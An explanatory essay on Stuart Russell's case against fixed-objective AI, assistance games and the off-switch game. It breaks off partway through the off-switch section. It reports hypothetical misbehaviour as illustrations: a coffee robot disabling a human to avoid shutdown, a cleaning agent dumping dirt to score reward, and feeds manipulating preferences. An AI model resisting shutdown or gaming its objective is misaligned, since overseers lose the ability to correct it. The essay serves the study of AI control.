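# Stuart Russell's "standard model" of AI and his case for abandoning it

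## What is the "standard model" of AI, and why does Russell want it abandoned?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the main AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gave the name "standard model" to the way researchers have built AI since the field began, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell thinks this approach grows more dangerous as the machines improve. He wants researchers to build machines that pursue human preferences while uncertain what those preferences are.

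The basic unit of the theory is the agent, an entity that perceives and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the word to humans, robots, corporations and thermostats. A machine's objective is what someone builds or trains it to achieve. Often the objective is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and the machine's task is to maximize the total over time. Russell reserves the word "preferences" for a person's ranking of complete possible futures, including gambles between them. Most of his argument depends on the fact that an engineer can specify an objective, but nobody can write out a ranking of all possible futures.

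On the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. A navigation program is a simple case. The programmer gives it a map, a cost for each stretch of road (minutes, say) and a destination, and the program searches for the sequence of turns with the lowest total cost. Reinforcement learning handles problems where chance affects what an action leads to. Here the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The machine learns from experience a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of

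r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Neither program contains anything that checks whether minutes or rewards were the right thing to count.

Much of twentieth-century technology follows the same pattern of optimizing a function that someone specifies at the start. Control engineers minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize expected loss, operations researchers maximize rewards, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

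### Where the definition came from

Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends; a doctor, for example, does not ask whether to heal. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld accounted for chance by proposing that people should maximize expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of what an outcome is worth to the person. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a basis in axioms in 1944. One axiom is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Someone who prefers C to A instead will pay a little for each swap and keep losing money while cycling through the same three options. Anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some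 utility function.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require only that an agent's preferences be consistent. As Russell told the psychologist Steven Pinker in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), the axioms don't address how an agent might rationally come by those preferences. AI researchers adopted this idea of rationality, along with this omission, in the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1980s they accepted that a machine must act on uncertain knowledge of the world and of what its actions will do, but they continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective. Russell told Pinker that he bears some of the responsibility, because the first three editions of his textbook taught AI this way.

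Russell argues that the definition suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but fails for machines, which should pursue ours. Those objectives are in us, not in the machines. The difference does no harm in Go, because people only want the program to win and it can't affect anything beyond the board. Russell therefore treats the standard model as a special case that works when people can specify everything relevant that the machine can affect.

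### The argument against it

Outside such settings, Russell argues, nobody can state an objective completely and correctly. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he gave the example of the colour of the sky. No list of human values mentions it, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to contracts between people, which have gaps even when skilled lawyers draft them, because covering every case is impossible or costs too much and new information arrives after the signing.

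Russell knew of the problem long before 2019. In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that if a designer measures a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Course notes at Simon Fraser University give a version with a vacuum robot that cleans up the dirt, dumps it out and cleans it up again. Russell and Norvig proposed measuring whether the floor is clean, which is what the owner wants, though this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. By 2019 Russell no longer trusted this remedy for machines that act in the wider world.

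Russell calls this the King Midas problem. In the Greek myth, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish left out other things he cared about, so when he got exactly what he asked for, his food turned to gold too and he starved.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, applied this kind of story to computers. He imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity until a mountain of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points but the country may not survive. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better make certain that the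 purpose we give it is "the purpose which we really desire". He expected machines to work so fast that their owners would often learn what was going wrong too late to interfere. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credited him with stating the problem clearly and added that nobody had yet solved it.

A simple example helps show why a better machine can make matters worse. Suppose 100 units of resources must be divided between two things that people value, x and y, so that x + y = 100. The true value of a division is √(xy), which is high only when there is a fair amount of both. The designer forgets y and tells the machine to maximize x.

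| x (in the objective) | y (left out) | True value √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A weak machine that starts at x = 10 and reaches x = 50 helps its owners, who may well conclude that the objective is fine. A stronger machine continues to x = 100, where the true value is 0, although 50 was possible. With 1,000 units instead, it again delivers 0, although 500 was possible. The mistake in the objective is the same in each case, but the loss grows with the machine's power and resources.

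Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general results of this kind. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The robot's objective includes only J of these attributes, with J smaller than L. All the attributes share a resource constraint, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective has its lowest possible value in that state. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

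This alone does not guarantee disaster, because a floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm. For every level of utility u, the states that are feasible and worth at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Some attribute missing from the objective must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The square-root example fits only the first theorem, because y cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

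Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A feed that maximizes the sum of the first two raises both to about 7.1 and, if no attribute can go below zero, reduces the other two to zero, for a utility of about 14.1. In their plots, utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

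The theorems depend heavily on the assumptions that the robot optimizes without limit and that every attribute draws on the same resources. They give no reason to expect the loss of something people value if the machine can leave it alone without sacrificing any of its own objective.

Russell also argues that nearly any objective gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, which would keep them from correcting a bad objective. He made this argument in a 2019 dispute on Facebook with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then the company's head of AI research. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell describes a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some small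 chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 in 100, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best plan includes pressing it. This doesn't require anyone to program in fear of death or love of power, because the robot can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off, and the same holds for almost any other task.

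The neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that began the dispute, attacked the assumption that pressing the button carries no risk for the robot. Humans might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. He is right that this matters, because if the attack has more than a 1 in 100 chance of ending the errand, the robot does better to leave the human alone. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he is also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The toy result is certain, but how often it applies to real machines is an open question. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, later complained that nobody in the exchange had asked the useful question of how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that machines learn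 to seek it.

Russell uses social media as a present-day example. His October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* states that feeds that maximize clicks learn to do so by manipulating human preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the mechanism. An algorithm can raise its long-run total of clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. The paper is more cautious about the consequences, saying only that this effect "may be contributing" to polarization.

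The more cautious wording is better. Clicks are a poor measure of what readers value, and LeCun did not dispute that Facebook had needed to change course. Manipulation is a stronger charge, and it requires an algorithm that gives weight to clicks far in the future. An algorithm that chooses each post only for the next click gains nothing by changing the reader's preferences, though it may change them by accident. The charge also calls for measurements of how users' preferences change, but the paper supports it only with a magazine article that Russell wrote with two colleagues. The feeds are therefore good evidence that large companies deploy wrong objectives, but on this evidence it remains a plausible hypothesis that the algorithms learn to change people's preferences.

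### Three sceptics

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the kind of machine in Russell's stories could exist. In one, a superintelligent climate-control system restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, objects that this system supposedly outdoes every human in general wisdom and social skill yet lacks common sense. She argues that human intelligence is inseparable from emotions, desires and social judgement, and she expects the same of any machine with comparable generality. Such a machine's goals, in her view, would develop within human society rather than simply being inserted. According to a listener's summary of their 2021 debate on the Munk Debates podcast, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that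 a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean by an incomplete instruction.

Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks by arguing that a machine may know its plan causes problems for people, but those problems don't count against the plan unless they are part of its objective. This argument rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse trips to addresses divisible by 17.

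That answers the hope that understanding alone would keep people safe, but not Mitchell's deeper claim. Russell can fairly point out that reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal, but Mitchell questions whether a machine of that kind could ever become generally intelligent. In her December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she wrote that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals until humans insert them. Even if she is right, that is limited reassurance. Human upbringing produces people with all sorts of goals, some of them cruel, and a machine that picked up its goals the same way would have goals that nobody had chosen.

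Pinker objects to how these stories portray engineers. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible. It also has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. For a machine to flood a town to regulate the water behind a dam, its designers would have to give it one goal and power over the infrastructure without testing it, and it is hard to see why anyone would call such a machine intelligent. Pinker also thinks that people confuse intelligence with dominance because natural selection happened to produce both in humans. He adds that false alarms do harm. In his view, fear of nuclear power has held back a technology that would help against climate change.

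Russell calls the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. However many goals the designers list, they add up to a single ranking of possible futures, which has to match the human ranking wherever the machine's actions can lead. An objective with a thousand terms may lack a million others. He has little faith in testing either. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug in the arithmetic circuits. The safety culture on which Pinker relies consists, when it works, of people pointing out failure modes, and Russell says that in AI "the standard model is the failure mode".

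Russell has the stronger logical argument. Pinker granted that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, and adding more goals does not change the structure of the problem. They still disagree about what people will build. Pinker expects tools for particular problems, and he argues that the complexity that keeps engineers from foreseeing every failure would also keep a machine from acquiring near-miraculous powers. Their outlooks were closer than their tone suggests. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy us, partly because he expects early warnings.

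LeCun's case is the most practical. He and Zador wrote that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. He argued that even the coffee robot loses its reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee. More importantly, he said, designers would build safeguards into the objective from the start and add new terms when something unforeseen went wrong, much as societies do with laws. Leaving out safeguards would be like building cars without brakes. He said Facebook had already made this kind of repair when it stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier and dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

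Russell took the Facebook story as proof of his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people for hours every day. Facebook was able to reset the objective, but Russell thought fossil-fuel corporations had been harder to correct. He regards them as maximizers of a fixed objective, profit, that foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to correct them. LeCun replied that he thought the two of them agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He saw little risk that anyone would inadvertently build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He added that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, which was fair in 2019 but no longer is. LeCun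 and Mitchell held to their general position in June 2023, when they argued together in Toronto against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

A second version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is relevant to LeCun's remedy. In it, the person regularly gives the robot a new objective, naming the attributes that matter most at the time. The person's utility rises with every round until too many attributes matter equally. Correcting the objective along the way can therefore work, but only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who mediated the 2019 exchange, had doubts about speed because, as agents grow more powerful, each misalignment does more harm and leaves less time to respond. The robot must also not hinder people from changing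 its objective. The coffee argument applies here too, because a new objective usually means a worse outcome as measured by the one the machine already has.

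## What does Russell want to put in its place?

Russell wants a machine that has no settled objective of its own to defend, because its task includes finding out what people want. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for building one:

1. The machine's one objective is to realize human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

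These principles are guidance for researchers and can't be programmed directly into a machine. The first makes the machine purely altruistic. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics told robots to protect their own existence. Russell told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he needs no such law, because a machine that serves human preferences already has a reason to keep itself working for as long as people benefit from it. He thinks the principle also protects human autonomy. People don't want to become feeble and dependent, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

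The second principle is where Russell breaks with the standard model, and he expects it to make the new machines safe. The third lets them learn people's preferences from behaviour, which for Russell includes inaction, commands, requests and permissions, along with the artifacts and social structures that people have built. Novels are also evidence, because they show characters making choices. A machine could use all this to form a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to different possible preferences before it sees evidence about a particular person. It would then adjust those probabilities to fit the individual, who might, for example, be a vegan who voted for Donald Trump.

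### Why watching people is not enough

Part of Russell's method dates from 1998, when he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which he later developed with Andrew Ng. It reverses reinforcement learning by inferring from a person's behaviour the reward function they are pursuing. People make such inferences all the time. If we see someone press buttons at a cash machine, we assume they want money, but if they step back and do it again in front of a camera, we conclude they are acting in a film.

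One common version uses Bayes' rule. Let θ stand for one candidate set of preferences and a for an action that the machine observes. Then

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ).

Candidates that made the action likely gain probability at the expense of the others. The result is the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains why a robot should do more than work out a person's reward function this way and then pursue it. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who craves coffee every morning would crave coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize reward for the human. A harder problem is that the method assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if alone. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee while a robot watches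 is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first results are undrinkable. The robot might also ask what a button does. The method doesn't allow for this kind of teaching and learning, because it assumes that the robot passively watches an expert.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a game for two cooperating players, a human H and a robot R. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. It has these parts:

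- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the two players act in state s
- Θ, the set of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players share
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over the starting state and the preferences, which both players know
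- γ, the discount factor

At the start, s₀ and θ are drawn at random from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Together they try to maximize the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. The robot must base its actions only on the history of states and actions. The reward includes no bonus for teaching or asking questions, but both are worth doing whenever a better-informed robot will earn more of the shared reward.

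Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, but the robot here, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. The only thing that can go wrong between the players is therefore that one of them lacks information. The mathematics rests on the large assumption that engineers can build such a robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning its current probabilities for θ. A player's best action could in principle have depended on everything that had happened so far, but this result means the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history. To prove it, they imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". A single planner can then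 solve the whole game, with only θ hidden from it. With 100 states of the world and 10 possible values of θ, the planner has to consider 100 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of state and θ, however long the game lasts.

In cooperative games where both players keep receiving private information, the planner must also track what each might have seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. The best general methods for those games take doubly exponential time. The structure of the assistance game removes one of the two exponentials, but the problem is still hard. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose at every step among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules that assign her an action for each value of θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 paper, gives efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal policies,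 but for a particular version of the game that they play repeatedly.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot can't update its belief from the human's action alone. It has to know her whole policy, because an action is informative only when compared with what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

### Paperclips and staples

An example from the 2016 paper shows why a person should sometimes teach instead of doing what she likes best. A human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely.

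An "expert" who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. But if θ is really 0.49, she likes the two almost equally.

| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
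| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. If θ is below 0.5, she gets a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) from making staples and 1 + 50 from making one of each. These are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so the lower limit is θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. In equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between these limits, and the robot correctly infers from her choice that she wants a mixture.

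The theorem this example proves is only that, in some games, acting as an expert is not the best way to instruct a robot that expects expert behaviour. In this game, teaching makes little difference on average. The human needs it for only about 11 per cent of the values of θ, and it raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3.

The paper also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly sampled reward functions in versions of the task with 3 and 10 terrain features. Demonstrations designed to teach the robot did better than expert demonstrations on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it had inferred.

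*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated kitchen in which teaching mattered much more. The human wants one of several recipes and can't or won't say which. In one case, she wants soup but the robot expects salad. She waits for a turn instead of adding spinach, and the robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added it. With four possible recipes and a human who makes occasional mistakes, the pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and the human took no account of its inferences.

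These were simulated humans who behaved as the robot's model predicted. Real people and robots would also have to settle on the same conventions. If a person thinks the blue button will get her the red object, she will press blue when she wants red. A robot that expects this will serve her well, but it will fail her every time if it assumes that blue means blue. The 2016 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the human and the robot agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

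### Does the robot still have a fixed objective?

The 2016 paper states that the robot always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". A critic could fairly ask whether Russell has left the standard model, since the designer still writes down a function R and the robot still maximizes its expected value. The human's preferences are another fact the robot doesn't know, like the position of an obstacle behind a wall, and AI researchers have planned around unknown facts since the 1980s.

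Russell grants that if a machine can never learn more about θ, its uncertainty makes no practical difference, because it can average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a definite objective. In the office-supplies game, for example, a robot that starts with the uniform prior and sees nothing acts as if θ were 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it can watch a single expert demonstration before it acts, its output is worth 67.5 on average. A designer could not produce this gain by fixing a single objective beforehand, because the robot's choice has to vary with what it sees. For Russell, then, the two models differ in the preference information that flows from people to the machine while it runs, and the standard model is the special case in which there is nothing left to learn.

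This is a good answer, though it implies that a robot becomes a standard-model machine once it stops learning. In the second half of the office-supplies game, the human can no longer tell the robot anything, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best policy is then to maximize reward for the average θ.

The new model keeps the optimizer, but the designer instructs it to find out what people want and serve that, instead of giving it a fixed description of what they want. This gives a robot a reason to correct a mistaken belief about θ (what people want), whereas it would have no reason to correct a mistaken reward function. Russell told 80,000 Hours that many machines trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective at all. The reward shaped them in training, but they have no way to check whether it was the wrong one.

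It is much less clear how to build such an instruction into a real machine. *Book review*, a post about *Human Compatible* on the forum LessWrong, asks how engineers could encode an objective that depends on concepts like "human" and "preference" before the machine has learned a lot about the world. They might have the machine treat its current prediction of people's preferences as its objective. But a naive machine could predict that King Midas will be happier with his golden touch, and then resist learning that he regrets it. The game avoids this problem in theory because the belief about θ and the reward R are separate. The reviewer was fairly convinced by Russell that machines built to his rules would be relatively safe, but saw only a 5 or 10 per cent chance that the rules are a good solution to the risks of AI.

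### Irrational, conflicting and changing preferences

Even with this instruction, the machine has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and people often act against their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell answers that the machine must model how people think, including their limited computing power and their habit of breaking a large goal into smaller ones. For example, someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction, then a sentence, then a word, without comparing all possible essays.

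A common first step is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a)).

Here U(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choices are random. The formula allows for slips like the losing move. Some allowance for error helps, since the robot in the navigation task did best when it expected its teacher to be good but imperfect. But no method works if the person makes too many errors. In the kitchen, lowering β from 5 to 1 cut the success rate from 97 to 29 per cent.

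Real mistakes also have patterns. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention that people's choices depend on how the options are worded, and that people misjudge very high and very low probabilities. They also cite a more fundamental result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. The formula gives the same behaviour if β and U both change sign, so a person who usually gets what she wants looks just like one who wants the opposite and usually fails. More observation can't separate the two, and neither can a preference for simpler explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. That seems reasonable, but designers have to supply the assumption. Russell's third principle therefore needs help, because a machine that learns from behaviour must also be told how to interpret it.

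People also want different things. Russell does not propose one set of values for everybody. *Human Compatible* states that a machine could in principle learn billions of separate models, one for each person on Earth, in a passage that *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* quotes. This takes care of learning, but the machine must still act when the models conflict. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the machine and all the people satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

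U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and they can't be inferred from people's behaviour. If someone multiplied all of one person's utilities by ten, that person would make the same choices as before but count for ten times as much in the sum.

Russell lists this comparison between people as an open problem, along with how to handle evil people's preferences. He told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. Perhaps they could, but then the programmers would decide which preferences are harmful, and the machine would serve their values as well as everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add two practical objections to a single machine that serves all of humanity: the computation is intractable, and no company that could build such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial.

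Changes in preferences over time are harder still to handle, because the 2016 definition assumes that θ is static. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also sees a danger in his own first principle, since a machine could realize people's preferences more fully by gradually making those preferences easier to satisfy. He suggests that machines learn "meta-preferences", our preferences about which ways of changing our preferences are acceptable.

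Meta-preferences settle some cases, since most people would object to a machine that secretly made them want less. When someone tries new foods and discovers what she likes, the game needs only a small extension in which the human also learns about θ. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to people whose values change without their becoming better informed, or who adapt their wishes to oppressive conditions. Their meta-preferences may have changed as well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through their dealings with AI systems, so a machine that only satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting them from shaping them. Russell has identified the right problem, but meta-preferences are not yet a worked-out solution.

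### Is there a utility function to learn?

All these difficulties presuppose that each person has a true θ, however hard it is to find, and some critics doubt that. Part of their complaint concerns only the formula. Russell defines preferences as rankings of complete futures, but the game adds up rewards step by step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a sum can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because the value of an act today depends on what someone said last year. A designer can fix this by including a record of the promise in the state of the world.

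Their main objection is that people can't always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, and yet not be indifferent. A small improvement to one option, such as an extra $100 a year abroad, can test this. If she had been indifferent, she would now choose to move, because u(stay) = u(move) implies that u(move + $100) is greater than u(stay). If she is still torn, no single utility function describes her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

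The gaps don't have to be irrational either. The usual worry is that someone with gaps could trade one option for an incomparable one, then trade that for something worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further and argues that the true utility function an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. He credits Russell with improving on earlier methods, but objects that the robot is uncertain only about which utility function a person has. He is right on this point, because every member of Θ is a complete reward function, so no evidence could lead the robot to conclude that the person has none.

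A standard way to allow for incomplete preferences is to describe a person by a set of utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend assistance games to such preferences in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently the next time. If she can answer that she cannot compare them, the robot need not mistake the gap in her preferences for irrationality.

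Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone the problem. To act, the robot must pick one option, which requires a hidden set of weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time, and he thinks relying on human decisions does not scale. He is right that a machine making millions of quick decisions can't ask about each one. But it would need to ask only when the utility functions disagree and the outcome matters, and in those cases asking seems right. The woman deciding whether to emigrate has no common measure either, and she still has to decide. His argument is much weaker against a machine that leaves the choice to her than against one that presents an option as the best answer for her.

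Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and they want the people a system affects to negotiate those standards. Citing the 2016 paper, they say a good assistant does not presume to be certain of what a person wants. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is better, and it may refuse to harm others. The proposal keeps Russell's second principle but drops his first, because a person's preferences become something the assistant takes into account in doing its job well. As Russell would recognize, a written list of standards can have gaps just as a written objective can, so the assistant would still need a way to learn what its role requires in cases nobody foresaw.

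## Does uncertainty make a machine accept being switched off?

Russell claims that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a reason to leave its off switch alone, unlike the coffee robot, which had a reason to disable the human who might switch it off. In *Human Compatible* he calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems. His main support is a theorem about a very small assistance game, which he published with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

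### The game and its theorem

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot tries to maximize value for her, and it has three options:

- act at once without consulting her, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0)

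Suppose she is rational, so that she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Write G for the expected gain from the good cases, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), and L for the expected loss from the bad ones, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). A robot that waits collects the gains and avoids the losses, so waiting is worth G. Acting at once is worth G − L. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the margin by which waiting beats the better of the other two options:

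Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{G, L}

Written out in full, this is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero and waiting is the single best choice.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses Russell's example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. As far as the robot knows, U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. The good cases have a probability of 0.6 and an average of 30, so G = 18. The bad cases have a probability of 0.4 and an average of −20, so L = 8. Booking at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 18, so Δ = 8.

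The extra 8 is the value of information. The owner's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to know. If she stops the booking, it would have been bad for her, so the robot gains by being stopped. This works only because her decision depends on U. If the robot believed the switch went off at random, waiting could never be worth more than the better of acting and switching itself off.

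The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If U lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. If the robot learns that U lies between 20 and 30, both are worth 25, so Δ is 0 and the robot has no reason either to bypass the switch or to respect it. If the owner also presses the switch by mistake 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 0.95 × 25 = 23.75, and the robot prefers to book at once.

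The theorem therefore requires a robot that is unsure whether the action is good or bad, since being unsure only how good it is doesn't help. The human's choices must track her interests. The robot must assign the right probabilities to U and have a correct model of how she decides. Finally, asking must not itself make her worse off. In the hotel example, the robot would book without asking if the question lowered its owner's utility by more than 8.

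### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They argue that the car shouldn't give its passenger an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler pressing the switch would be very little evidence that something was wrong.

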